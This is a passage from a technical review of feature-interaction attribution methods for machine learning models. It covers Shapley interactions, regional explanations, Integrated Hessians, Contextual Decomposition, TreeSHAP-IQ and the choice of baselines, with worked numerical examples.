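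Interaction indices have the same problem. Suppose the model outputs x₁x₂ when x₆ is negative and x₃x₄ when x₆ is positive, both signs of x₆ are equally likely, and all features are independent with mean zero. For an input with a negative x₆ and x₃ = x₄ = 1, the pairwise difference for features 3 and 4 is 0 with feature 6 kept and ½ with it masked. The Shapley interaction index weights these two cases equally, so the pair's score is ¼, although the model does not use x₃x₄ for this input.

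Amoukou and Brunel regard such scores as errors because a local explanation should not credit features that have no local effect. Their objection is strong if the user wants to know which formula the model applied, but weaker if the user wants to know why the output differs from the average. The average can include inputs with a positive x₆, for which x₃ and x₄ matter.

### Regional explanations

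One compromise between local and global explanation is to divide the data into regions where interactions are weak and explain each region separately. A single average can then represent most predictions in a region. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects* illustrates why this is needed with a three-feature model in which the effect of x₁ is +3x₁ when x₃ is positive and −3x₁ otherwise. The global partial dependence curve of x₁ is almost flat, so x₁ appears to have no influence.

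The paper's algorithm, GADGET, first draws a curve for each row of the data, showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the row's other values stay fixed. It shifts each curve to a mean of zero, which removes every effect that does not involve that feature. Any remaining spread among the curves must come from interactions. GADGET then tries many ways to split the data in two on a feature's value, keeps the split that leaves the least spread, and repeats the process within each part. In the example, it made one split, at x₃ ≈ 0, which removed almost all the spread.

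*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) generalises this and several related algorithms. It searches for regions in which different explanation methods agree, because methods that treat interactions differently give the same answer where there are no interactions. In a test on hourly bicycle rentals with three types of model, one level of splits left 26% to 30% of the original gap between individual curves and their average, two levels left 10% to 12%, and three levels (up to eight regions) left 3% to 4%. The splits on working day and hour separated the rush-hour peaks of working days from the afternoon peak of other days.

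A smooth effect can also produce a reduction of this size, so the reduction does not prove that the model has distinct regimes. For example, in x₁x₂ with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, halving the range of x₂ once, twice and three times leaves about 25%, 6% and 2% of the interaction's variance. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may require many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read. To address this, they leave interactions between pairs intact and split only to remove interactions among three or more features. With this change, the algorithm split the bicycle data on working day and left the joint effect of hour and temperature for the user to inspect in a plot.

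Amoukou and Brunel form regions by clustering rows instead of splitting on feature values. For each row, they measure how much worse the prediction becomes when they train a model without a given feature. They then group rows with similar results for all features and report each group's averages. The method needs true outcomes and one additional model per feature, and it scores only single features. Herbinger and colleagues warn that clustering often produces regions that are hard to interpret.

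Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, doubt that one global summary can adequately describe a highly interactive model. But a complete local explanation can also be unreadable. For one bicycle-rental prediction, scoring all 1,024 sets of ten features gave 751 non-zero values. Their method divides the features, not the data, into groups for each prediction. It looks for groups whose separate effects add up closely to the prediction, while penalizing large groups. In the rental example, it attributed the high demand mainly to two groups, one describing a dry and fairly warm day for winter and the other a Saturday with little wind.

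### How a feature acts in one prediction

Even a correct local score leaves open how a feature acts. Oh's taxonomy, published in August 2026, addresses this by comparing a feature's effect alone with its effect in context. With v as before, and averaging over rows drawn from the training data to represent masked features, it computes three quantities for feature i:

- A, the standalone effect: the output with only i kept, minus the output with everything masked.
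- B, the effect in context: the full prediction, minus the output with only i masked.
- C, the effect of the other features: the output with only i masked, minus the output with everything masked.

The difference B − A is the interaction between feature i and all the other features combined. Oh then assigns one of six labels by comparing the quantities with a threshold for the smallest effect worth reporting. The default threshold is a tenth of the output's standard deviation.

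| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both below the threshold |
| Standalone | A and B are nearly equal |
| Reversed | A and B have opposite signs |
| Amplified | B is larger than A in size |
| Redundant | B is smaller than A, and the other features reproduce at least half of the lost effect |
| Gated | B is smaller than A, and the other features do not make up for it |

The OR and AND cases that share an interaction of −0.25 now receive different labels. In both, feature 1 has a standalone effect of 0.25 and no effect in context. But C is +0.25 for OR, which makes up for the lost effect, and −0.25 for AND, which does not. Feature 1 is therefore labeled redundant for OR and gated for AND.

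On fitted models with known logic, the taxonomy identified the right mechanism in 86% to 88% of cases. A simpler rule that used only the scores of feature 1 and of the pair reached about 50% and never distinguished redundant from gated features. The improvement comes from the taxonomy, not from a better way of measuring interactions, because Oh obtained 88% to 91% by applying similar rules to k-SII scores. The labels are sensitive to the threshold. In a separate test, labels on fitted models matched those on the true function about 95% of the time at the default threshold, but only 60% to 70% of the time when Oh lowered the threshold to a hundredth of the standard deviation. The labels also don't identify which feature is responsible for the interaction, which requires a separate search over pairs.

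Oh's earlier, global version of the method had no equivalent of "gated" or "reversed", because these are visible only in single predictions. A global score can also hide a change in an interaction's direction. In a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges, the interaction between smoking and the other features added an average of $7,198 to the predicted charges for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, but subtracted an average of $8,804 for smokers below 30. A signed average over all smokers would largely cancel these effects, while an average of magnitudes would show a strong interaction but not the change in direction.

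## Does the method need to see inside the model?

The single tick for "architecture agnostic" doesn't show how much access to the model a method needs. Some methods only run the model and read its outputs. Others also need gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. A few read the model's weights or rely on a particular internal structure. Anyone who has a network's weights can also compute its gradients and outputs, so each level of access includes the ones before it.

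A method can be architecture agnostic without being model agnostic. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on tree ensembles and hand-written rules. Integrated Hessians is architecture agnostic, with reservations about ReLU, but not model agnostic.

| Access needed | Methods | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor index, ArchDetect, SPEX | Any model |
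| Gradients | Input Hessian, Integrated Hessians | Neural networks and other differentiable models |
| Weights or structure | Neural Interaction Detection | Feed-forward networks |
| Weights or structure | Contextual Decomposition | Networks for whose layers someone has written splitting rules |
| Weights or structure | Group Expected Hessian | Bayesian neural networks |

### Reading interactions from first-layer weights

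A hidden unit in a feed-forward network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, prove that features can interact only if they all reach some common hidden unit. Otherwise the output would be a sum of parts that each leave out one of the features, which is the definition of no interaction. On its own this rule excludes almost nothing, because in a typical network every feature reaches every unit through some non-zero weight. Neural Interaction Detection therefore measures how strongly the features meet. For a group of features at one first-layer unit, the strength is

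(influence of the unit on the output) × (average size of the group's weights into the unit).

The method calculates a unit's influence by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then adding up the results. For common activation functions, this is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's value. The average of a feature group's weights has to be zero if any of them is zero, since that feature then takes no part. It should also change less when weights that are already large change. The minimum meets these conditions, but the arithmetic mean and the maximum don't.

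Suppose a unit has weights of 3, 2 and 0.1 for three features and an influence of 1.5. If we use the minimum as the average, the pair of features 1 and 2 has a strength of 1.5 × 2 = 3, while the group of all three has a strength of 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

At each unit, the method sorts the features by weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on, then adds up each group's strengths across units. With 50 features and 100 first-layer units, this produces at most 4,900 candidates, compared with about 10¹⁵ possible groups. To decide where to cut off the ranking, Tsang and colleagues fit an additive model with terms for the top-ranked groups. The method is global because no individual input enters the calculation.

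It also detects only interactions created in the first layer. In ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1), each first-layer unit receives one feature and the interaction arises in the second layer, so the method gives the pair a strength of zero. Tsang and colleagues accepted this restriction for speed and found that first-layer weights were enough for good detection in their tests.

### Same function, different weights

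A method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores to any two models that have the same output for every input. Janizek and colleagues point out that Neural Interaction Detection lacks this property, because two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers. The additive function x₁ + x₂ is enough to show it. One network can compute it as

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),

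and another as

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The two networks give the same output for every input, and the two features do not interact. Neural Interaction Detection still gives the pair a strength of 2 in the first network, 1 from each hidden unit, because both features feed into both units. In the second network, it gives the pair a strength of 0.

To keep main effects from producing spurious interactions in this way, Tsang and colleagues train the network with a small additional network for each feature and combine their outputs with the main network's output. The additional networks can then model the main effects, while a penalty on the main network's weights suppresses unimportant connections. This helps someone who trains a network in order to find interactions in data. To explain a network that already exists, the user would have to train a substitute, and the results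 would describe that substitute rather than the existing network.

Methods that use only outputs are implementation invariant, and so are methods that use exact derivatives, because equal functions have equal derivatives. Whether this property is desirable depends on what the method is meant to explain. A researcher who wants to know how a network carries out a computation needs a method that can distinguish the two networks above. But if the goal is to explain which features jointly affect a prediction, a score of 2 for an additive function is wrong.

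### Splitting the signal inside the network

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced Contextual Decomposition for LSTMs, which read a text word by word and update an internal state after each word. The user chooses a phrase, such as "not bad", and the method divides every internal state into a part that comes from the phrase and a remainder. The remainder includes the effects of the other words and any joint effects they have with the phrase.

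Weighted sums are easy to divide because they are additive. Activation functions are not additive, so the method adds the incoming signals in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. This is the Shapley value again, but for at most four signals at a time, so it takes little compute. Suppose the phrase sends a signal of 1 into a tanh function and the context sends −0.5. The result is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46. The phrase contributes 0.76 if it comes first and 0.92 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.84. The context's share is −0.38.

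LSTMs also multiply signals by gates, which control how much information enters the state and how much remains. Multiplying out the product gives terms that the method can sort. If one factor is 0.3 from the phrase plus 0.2 from the context, and the other is 0.4 plus 0.5, their product is 0.45:

- Phrase times phrase gives 0.12, which goes to the phrase.
- The two mixed terms give 0.15 and 0.08, which are interactions with the context and go to the remainder.
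- Context times context gives 0.10, which also goes to the remainder.

After the last word, the method multiplies the phrase's part by the weights of the output layer to get the phrase's score. Subtracting the scores of "not" and "bad" from the score of "not bad" gives an interaction score for the pair.

In the phrase "used to be my favorite", Contextual Decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other methods that Murdoch and colleagues tried rated "favorite" as neutral or negative, because their word scores included the effect of the surrounding phrase. They also compared each method's scores for single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression on the same movie reviews. The correlation was 0.76 for Contextual Decomposition, 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for the rest. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses,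 the correlation for Contextual Decomposition was 0.52, within the other methods' range of 0.34 to 0.56. Agreement with a logistic regression suggests that the scores are sensible, but it is weak evidence that they explain the LSTM, which is a different model.

The phrase's part differs from what the network would compute from the phrase alone. In the tanh example, the phrase has a share of 0.84 but would produce 0.76 without the context. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the whole decomposition as an approximation because it treats nonlinear effects as sums and needs a rule for dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions. Some of these rules are conventions. A phrase term multiplied by a bias (a constant that the network adds to a sum) counts toward the phrase, while a product of two biases counts toward the remainder. Janizek and colleagues identify the treatment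 of biases as the reason Contextual Decomposition is not implementation invariant.

Contextual Decomposition needs a new splitting rule for each new type of layer. Janizek and colleagues gave it only a partial mark for architecture because nobody had adapted it to transformers. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) has since applied the approach to transformers to find circuits, the internal components that together produce a behavior. Finding circuits is a different task from scoring groups of input words, but the adaptation still removes the main objection to the method's range. The partial mark remains appropriate because researchers had to do new work for each architecture.

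### Why Group Expected Hessian needs a Bayesian network

A Hessian can be computed for any smooth network, but Group Expected Hessian needs a Bayesian one because *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) aims to find interactions in noisy data and measure how certain each one is. A single trained network gives one Hessian at each input, which does not show whether another network that fit equally well would have learned the same interaction. Drawing several sets of weights from a Bayesian network gives several Hessians, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

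The method also groups inputs into regions before combining their Hessians, so that positive interactions in one region do not cancel negative ones in another.

In their survey, Tsang and colleagues credit the method with better control over false detections and missed interactions when data are noisy. Work on the method also showed that detection improves as the network's predictions improve, which Neural Interaction Detection only assumes. Tsang and colleagues question whether people can train Bayesian networks accurately enough. Someone who only wants to explain an ordinary network could average its Hessians over regions without measuring uncertainty. The restriction to Bayesian networks therefore comes more from the method's purpose than from its mathematics.

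### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

Integrated Hessians needs gradients but no knowledge of how the layers are arranged. Let φᵢ(x) be the Integrated Gradients score of feature i, which is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the integral of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. Janizek and colleagues observe that this score is itself a function of the input x. One can therefore apply Integrated Gradients to φᵢ and ask how much feature j contributed to it:

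Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂φᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dt.

To find the derivative inside this integral, take two different features i and j. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) does not depend on xⱼ, so only the integral in φᵢ has to be differentiated. A change in xⱼ moves the point x′ + α(x − x′) by α times as much, which gives

∂φᵢ(x)/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα.

The outer integral evaluates this at x′ + t(x − x′) instead of x. There the distance from the baseline is t(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which adds a factor of t, and the result is

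Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αt · ∂²f(x′ + αt(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dt.

If i and j are the same feature, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) also changes with xⱼ, so the formula has an extra term with a first derivative. All the cells of the grid add up to the output minus the baseline output.

Integrated Hessians evaluates second derivatives only along the straight line from baseline to input. If u = αt is the fraction of the way along that line, the method's double integral equals a single integral with weight −u · ln u, which is zero at both ends and largest at u ≈ 0.37. The Input Hessian uses second derivatives only at the input itself, where the weight in Integrated Hessians is zero.

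The name "main effect" for the diagonal cells can mislead. For f = x₁x₂ with baseline 0, Integrated Gradients gives each feature x₁x₂/2. Applying it again splits each half equally, so all four cells contain x₁x₂/4. Half of the interaction is therefore on the diagonal, although this function has no main effects relative to the baseline. Janizek and colleagues describe the diagonal as what remains after subtracting all interactions, but only the portion that the method assigns to the off-diagonal cells is subtracted.

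The portion also varies with the shape of the function. At the input (1, 1), both x₁x₂ and x₁⁹x₂ have a pairwise difference of 1, but each off-diagonal cell is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second. This variation does not affect rankings among simple products, which helps explain why the method did well on the products in the 2020 experiment. It could distort a ranking of interactions with different shapes.

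In practice, a computer replaces the integrals with sums over a limited number of points. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were often enough and that fewer than 300 were always enough. The user can check the accuracy by comparing the sum of all cells with the change in output.

### Networks with no curvature

A ReLU network has zero second derivatives except at the kinks between its linear pieces, where they do not exist. All the curvature that produces interactions is at these kinks, but the method almost never evaluates the network exactly at one.

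For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with baseline (−1, −1) and input (1, 1), the pairwise difference is 2. The second derivatives are zero at every point the method would sample, so both off-diagonal cells are 0. The diagonal cells still have their first-derivative term and add up to about 0.61, but the output changes by 2, so checking the sum of the cells would reveal the error.

Janizek and colleagues solve the problem by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus when they explain the network:

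SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)).

(Both versions of their article have a minus sign in the exponent, which would produce the mirror image of ReLU.) SoftPlus rounds off the kink in ReLU, and a larger β makes it follow ReLU more closely. The greatest gap between the two functions is ln 2/β, or about 0.07 for β = 10. The second derivative of SoftPlus is a bump of height β/4. The area under it is 1 for any β, the same as the jump in ReLU's slope. As β grows, each off-diagonal cell in the example approaches 0.35 instead of 0, and the four cells add up to 2.

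Matching ReLU closely takes more computation because a narrow bump is easy to miss. For a single SoftPlus unit with d features, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to keep the error within ε grows at most in proportion to d · β²/ε. Raising β from 1 to 10 raises this bound a hundredfold. The bound leaves out the size of the weights and the distance between baseline and input, and the proof does not cover deeper networks. In tests on randomly weighted networks with five and ten hidden layers, the error also shrank faster when β was smaller.

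In the experiments for Archipelago, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu entered "N/A" for Integrated Hessians on models with ReLU. This is correct for the unmodified network, and the later survey by Tsang and colleagues makes the same objection to all methods based on mixed derivatives. But the objection is too strict for Integrated Hessians as Janizek and colleagues use it, because they replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation. The method then explains a slightly different network. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that the replacement barely changes the outputs and the single-feature scores. It can affect second derivatives much more, because their height near a kink grows with β, the parameter that sets how closely SoftPlus follows ReLU.

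The replacement also weakens implementation invariance. ReLU(z) and 2 · ReLU(z/2) are the same function, so two networks that differ only in which one they use give the same outputs. When SoftPlus replaces ReLU, the second version becomes SoftPlus with half the β, so the two networks can receive different interaction scores. The difference shrinks as β grows, but a larger β again requires more steps. This doesn't affect networks with smooth activations, such as the DistilBERT model from the film-review example. ArchDetect also avoids the problem, because it compares outputs at points a full step apart and needs no derivatives.

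### Hessians for image classifiers

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its full Hessian has about 23 billion entries. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing all of them. It starts from one important pixel, chosen with Integrated Gradients, computes only that pixel's row of the Hessian, and adds the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold. It then continues from the added pixels until the set reaches a size limit, such as 2,000 pixels. An image segmentation model divides the picture into regions so that the sets form coherent areas. The method produces five sets per image.

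Mehrotra and colleagues use Hessians only to find the sets. They score the sets with first derivatives along a path from a baseline image, because second derivatives can vanish where the network's output is flat. Detection can also miss pairs for this reason, since a pair whose Hessian entry is zero never exceeds the threshold. The test also requires a positive entry, so it skips pairs with negative interactions. Like ArchDetect, H-Sets builds groups by joining pairs, without testing whether the whole group acts jointly.

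They also found that SoftPlus introduced noisy interaction patterns. Their alternative is a smooth function based on √(z² + τ), where τ controls the amount of smoothing. If the choice of smoothing visibly changes which pixels interact, some of the detected interactions come from the smoothing, not the original network.

To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highest-scored pixels with estimates from neighboring pixels and recorded how far the classifier's accuracy fell. They tested four convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and on a collection of bird photographs. A higher value means a larger fall, and H-Sets had the highest value for every network on both collections:

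| Method | ImageNet | Birds | Seconds per image (VGG network, ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.06–0.30 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.13 |
| Archipelago | 0.21–0.32 | 0.06–0.55 | 9.4 |
| H-Sets | 0.26–0.38 | 0.60–0.65 | 23.6 |

It is not clear that the Hessians account for the faithfulness of H-Sets. Varying the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 left faithfulness on one network between 0.37 and 0.41, with no trend. Starting from random pixels instead of those chosen by Integrated Gradients had a larger effect, lowering faithfulness from 0.26 to 0.17 for one network on ImageNet and from 0.65 to 0.50 for another on the bird photographs. Integrated Gradients also came close to H-Sets on the bird photographs, in much less time. A more direct test would replace the Hessian search with a selection of nearby pixels and leave everything else unchanged.

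Mehrotra and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work, because these models process images as a sequence of patches. Even if a method can compute a Hessian for an architecture, it may not have a useful way to turn that Hessian into an explanation.

### What a restricted class of models makes possible

Methods that use the model's structure can compute exactly what general methods have to approximate. In a decision tree, an input follows one path of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds the prediction. If a feature is masked, the method can follow both branches of each split on that feature and weight each branch by the share of training rows that took it.

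Suppose a loan applicant reaches a leaf with the value 10 through a split on age, where 40% of rows go the same way, and a split on income, where 50% do. The leaf contributes 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 to the output if both features are masked, 5 if only age is kept, 4 if only income is kept, and 10 if both are. The pairwise difference is 10 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 3, which equals 10 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5).

Keeping a feature multiplies a leaf's contribution by a fixed factor, here 1/0.4 = 2.5 for age and 1/0.5 = 2 for income. If the applicant did not satisfy a split, the factor for that feature would be 0. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) uses this to compute Shapley interactions of any order without going through all the sets of features. Its algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, multiplies out expressions such as (2.5 + y)(2 + y). Each coefficient of the result is the sum of the contributions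 of all sets of one size. These sums are enough because the weights in the Shapley formulas depend only on the size of a set.

The algorithm visits each tree once per prediction. With n features, scoring all groups of s features multiplies the computation needed for single-feature scores by the number of ways to choose s − 1 features from n − 1. For 20 features, this factor is 19 for pairs and 171 for groups of three. TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times faster than a direct calculation on credit data with 20 features, but no faster on housing data with 8. For one applicant in the credit data, Muschalik and colleagues computed exact scores for groups of up to seven features and found almost no interactions of six or seven features.

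These scores are exact for one value function, in which the tree's own branches determine what happens to a masked feature. One can instead average over a set of reference inputs, but the amount of computation then grows with the size of the set.

One can also choose a neural network whose structure makes interactions explicit. A neural additive model is a sum of small networks, each with access to its own feature or group of features:

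F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + …

In models built from components, features that do not share a component cannot interact. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied what they call provable explanations for such models. A provable explanation here is the smallest set of features that guarantees the predicted class however the other features change within a given range, which makes it different from an interaction score.

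If every component has one feature, the number of checks needed to find this set grows linearly with the size of the model. In each check, a specialized program proves that the network keeps its prediction over a whole range of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues prove that allowing components to have even a small, fixed number of features makes the problem as hard as it is for general networks. The number of checks then grows exponentially in the worst case, under standard assumptions.

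They regain efficiency in two ways. One is to take the worst case for each component separately, even if two components would need different values for the same free feature. Suppose x₂ is free and appears in two components, whose values are −2 and 3 if x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the prediction doesn't change. This stricter test adds the two worst cases, gets −4 and rejects the explanation. It can therefore require more features than necessary, but any explanation that passes is valid.

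The alternative applies if the interactions are sparse. The algorithm merges overlapping components into separate blocks and finds the smallest set of features as long as the blocks are small. On nine tabular data sets, it found smaller sets on average than two simpler procedures that remove one feature at a time, and it was the fastest on seven. On the German credit data, its explanations contained 31% of the features, compared with 55% and 66% for the other two, and took 216 seconds on average, compared with 1,620 and 3,064. Allowing larger components improved the models' accuracy but made the search harder, and the algorithm had much more difficulty finishing with components of up to four features on the bicycle-rental data.

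Tree ensembles are common for tabular data, so many users can run TreeSHAP-IQ on a model they already have. The guarantees for additive models apply only if the user chose an additive model before training.

### Models behind an interface

Companies often offer a model only through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Users cannot access the weights or gradients, so they must rely on masking. They can remove words or blank out parts of an image, send the altered inputs to the model, and use the outputs to compute any score based on the value function. Kang and colleagues took this approach when they applied SPEX to a closed language model.

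Language model output is often partly random, so the same input can give different answers. If each value of v has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the pairwise difference has a standard deviation of 2σ, because it combines four values. The corresponding formula for three features combines eight values, which raises the standard deviation to about 2.8σ. Halving the noise takes four times as many calls, and the user usually has to pay for them.

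The type of output also matters. Suppose a model's log-odds are 0 at the baseline and each of two features adds 2. The log-odds are then additive, with a pairwise difference of 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so their pairwise difference is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. A user who receives probabilities can convert them to log-odds and choose the scale that suits the question. If the interface returns only the most likely class, all four runs could return the same class, and the user could not recover either difference.

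## Does the method work on any kind of data?

In the table by Janizek and colleagues, only Deep Feature Interaction Maps lacks the "data agnostic" tick. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for networks that predict, for example, where regulatory proteins bind to DNA. These proteins often bind in combination, so the effect of one binding pattern can depend on another. The method scores every letter of a sequence with an ordinary attribution method, changes one letter and computes the scores again. If changing one letter changes another letter's score, the two interact. Each position has three alternative letters, so 3,000 altered copies cover all pairs in a sequence of 1,000 letters. The method accurately identified known interactions between binding patterns in simulated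 sequences.

Blood pressure, by contrast, has no short list of alternative values. Janizek and colleagues explain that the method needs such a list because it averages over all the values the changed feature can take. Replacing feature j with only its baseline value could relax this restriction. For a model of two features, with the Shapley value as the attribution method, the change in feature 1's score would be half the pairwise difference. But the user would have to choose a baseline for the changed feature, which isn't necessary when the method tries every letter.

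Other methods need a sequence. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei et al., 2019) proposes two for text. Sampling and Occlusion measures how much the output changes when a phrase is masked. It averages this change over different surrounding words, supplied by a language model, so that the score does not depend on one particular context. Sampling and Contextual Decomposition combines the same sampling with Contextual Decomposition. Both methods worked on LSTMs and on BERT, a transformer, so they are limited more by data type than by architecture.

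Tsang and colleagues note that both methods apply only to sequence models and contiguous words, and they entered "N/A" for both in a comparison on images. Considering only contiguous words keeps the number of candidates small. A 20-word sentence has 210 contiguous phrases but more than a million possible groups of words. However, in "not really all that bad", neither method can score "not" and "bad" as a group without the three words between them. Tsang and colleagues found that some of BERT's interactions linked distant parts of a sentence.

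### What counts as a feature

Methods with the tick still need someone to divide the input into features, which can require a decision even for a table. For example, a heart disease data set that Janizek and colleagues used records the type of chest pain in four categories. If a modeller encodes these as four on/off columns, masking one column with a zero can produce a patient who belongs to no category, so the four columns have to count as one feature.

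In text, the obvious unit is the word. Each word is represented by a vector, and gradient methods score the word by adding up the scores of the vector's components. The convolutional network for film reviews used 32 numbers per word, so the interaction score of two words is a sum of 1,024 component scores, which can partly cancel each other out. Many language models split rarer words into pieces. BERT processed "lousy" as "lou" and "sy", so a method that treats each piece as a feature can report an interaction between two halves of one word.

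An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Tsang and colleagues used the Quickshift algorithm to divide each image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels. With 50 regions, there are only 1,225 pairs. They acknowledge that some users may want pixel-level explanations, which regions cannot give. Long prompts require the same compromise. If a prompt of 1,000 words has 50 sentences, treating each sentence as a feature also gives 1,225 pairs. For a prompt that contains several documents, each document can be a feature.

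The choice of unit also determines which effects count as interactions. In x₁x₂ + x₃, features 1 and 2 interact. Merging them into a single feature makes their product that feature's main effect, and the model has no interactions left. If an image model recognises a cat from an ear and a nose together, a method can detect this interaction only if the ear and nose lie in different regions. Two people who divide the same image differently can therefore disagree about whether a prediction involves an interaction without either being wrong.

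### What "absent" means

Sarpong and Commey list common reference inputs: all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, and references specific to one kind of data, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. Tsang and colleagues replaced words with an underscore and image regions with black. For text, Janizek and colleagues used the vector for padding, the filler that makes sentences equal in length.

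A baseline can coincide with a real value. If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the input equals it, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in Integrated Hessians is zero. Every interaction score that involves this pixel is then also zero, even if the model relies heavily on dark areas.

The meaning of zero also depends on how the modeller prepared the data. Systolic blood pressure in the heart disease data averaged 131.6 mm Hg, and no living patient has a pressure of zero. If the modeller first subtracts each column's average, zero means the average pressure.

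The model's output at the baseline also doesn't have to be neutral. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a sentiment model's output for "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the output was 0.81 for the sentence and 0.54 at the baseline, so the word scores explain a difference of only 0.28 (calculated before rounding). They attribute the 0.54 to the model's bias towards positive reviews, which is not included in any word's score.

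### Averaging over many baselines

When no single baseline is natural, one can average over several. Janizek and colleagues do this with Expected Hessians:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · αt · ∂²f(x′ + αt(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ], for two different features i and j.

E is the average over baselines x′ from a chosen distribution, usually the training data, and over α and t, which are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With one fixed baseline, this is Integrated Hessians. With many baselines, the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baselines. Each sample can use a new baseline, so there is no need for a full set of integration steps per baseline. Janizek and colleagues used 200 samples for their heart disease model and thought fewer would probably have been enough.

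They compared four baselines on simulated data with ten independent, normally distributed features. The outcome was a weighted sum of 20 products of two features each. For every sample, they ranked the interactions by score, multiplied the highest-ranked terms in the outcome by random noise, retrained the network and measured its error. A good ranking makes the error rise quickly because the noise falls on the largest terms. The four baselines were:

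- the minimum of each feature in the training data;
- one random point, drawn evenly from the range of each feature;
- many such random points, with the scores averaged;
- many rows of the training data, with the scores averaged.

Both averaging approaches did better than both single baselines, and training rows did better than random points. Janizek and colleagues show the result in a graph but don't report the numbers.

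The result follows almost directly from the formula. For a term c·x₁x₂, the score with a single baseline is c(x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂)/4. Averaging over training rows turns this into c·x₁x₂/4, because the features are independent with a mean of zero, so the scores are proportional to the true contributions. Random points from each feature's range average close to the middle of that range, which is near zero but seldom exactly zero.

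The minimum is much worse. Suppose it is −3 for every feature and the outcome includes the terms 2x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. If x₁ = x₂ = 0.1 and x₃ = x₄ = 1, the true contributions are 0.02 and 1, but the scores are 4.8 and 4.0, which reverses the order.

By the same calculation, a single baseline at the mean would have given c·x₁x₂/4 without any averaging, but Janizek and colleagues did not include it among the four. The experiment shows that the minimum and a random point are poor baselines for this task, but not that many baselines are better than one well-chosen baseline. Janizek and colleagues do not always expect many baselines to help when a natural baseline exists.

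### Correlated features

The features in that experiment were independent. When features are correlated, masking can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a model predicts California house prices from features that include latitude and longitude, and we explain its prediction for a house in San Diego using a house in San Francisco as the baseline. Computing the pairwise difference for the two coordinates requires the model's output at San Diego's latitude and San Francisco's longitude, and at the reverse combination. The first point is almost 500 km out in the Pacific, and the second is in Nevada. The training data contain no houses at either place, so training did not constrain the model's outputs there, but both outputs enter the score.

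Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle the masked features. Each gives a different value function and therefore a different version of functional ANOVA, the decomposition of a model into a constant, main effects and interactions:

- Baseline: set the masked features to fixed values.
- Marginal: average over values of the masked features from the data, regardless of the kept features.
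- Conditional: average only over values of the masked features that occur together with the kept ones.

The marginal version combines San Diego's latitude with longitudes from all over California, so some of the resulting points fall in the Pacific. The conditional version avoids this by using only longitudes that occur at that latitude.

The choice can change an interaction score even for a model as simple as f = x₁x₂. In this example, the input is (1, 1), the baseline is 0, and the two features are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ.

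| Version | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Pairwise difference | With ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | ρ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + ρ | 1.8 |
| Conditional | ρ | ρ | ρ | 1 | 1 − ρ | 0.2 |

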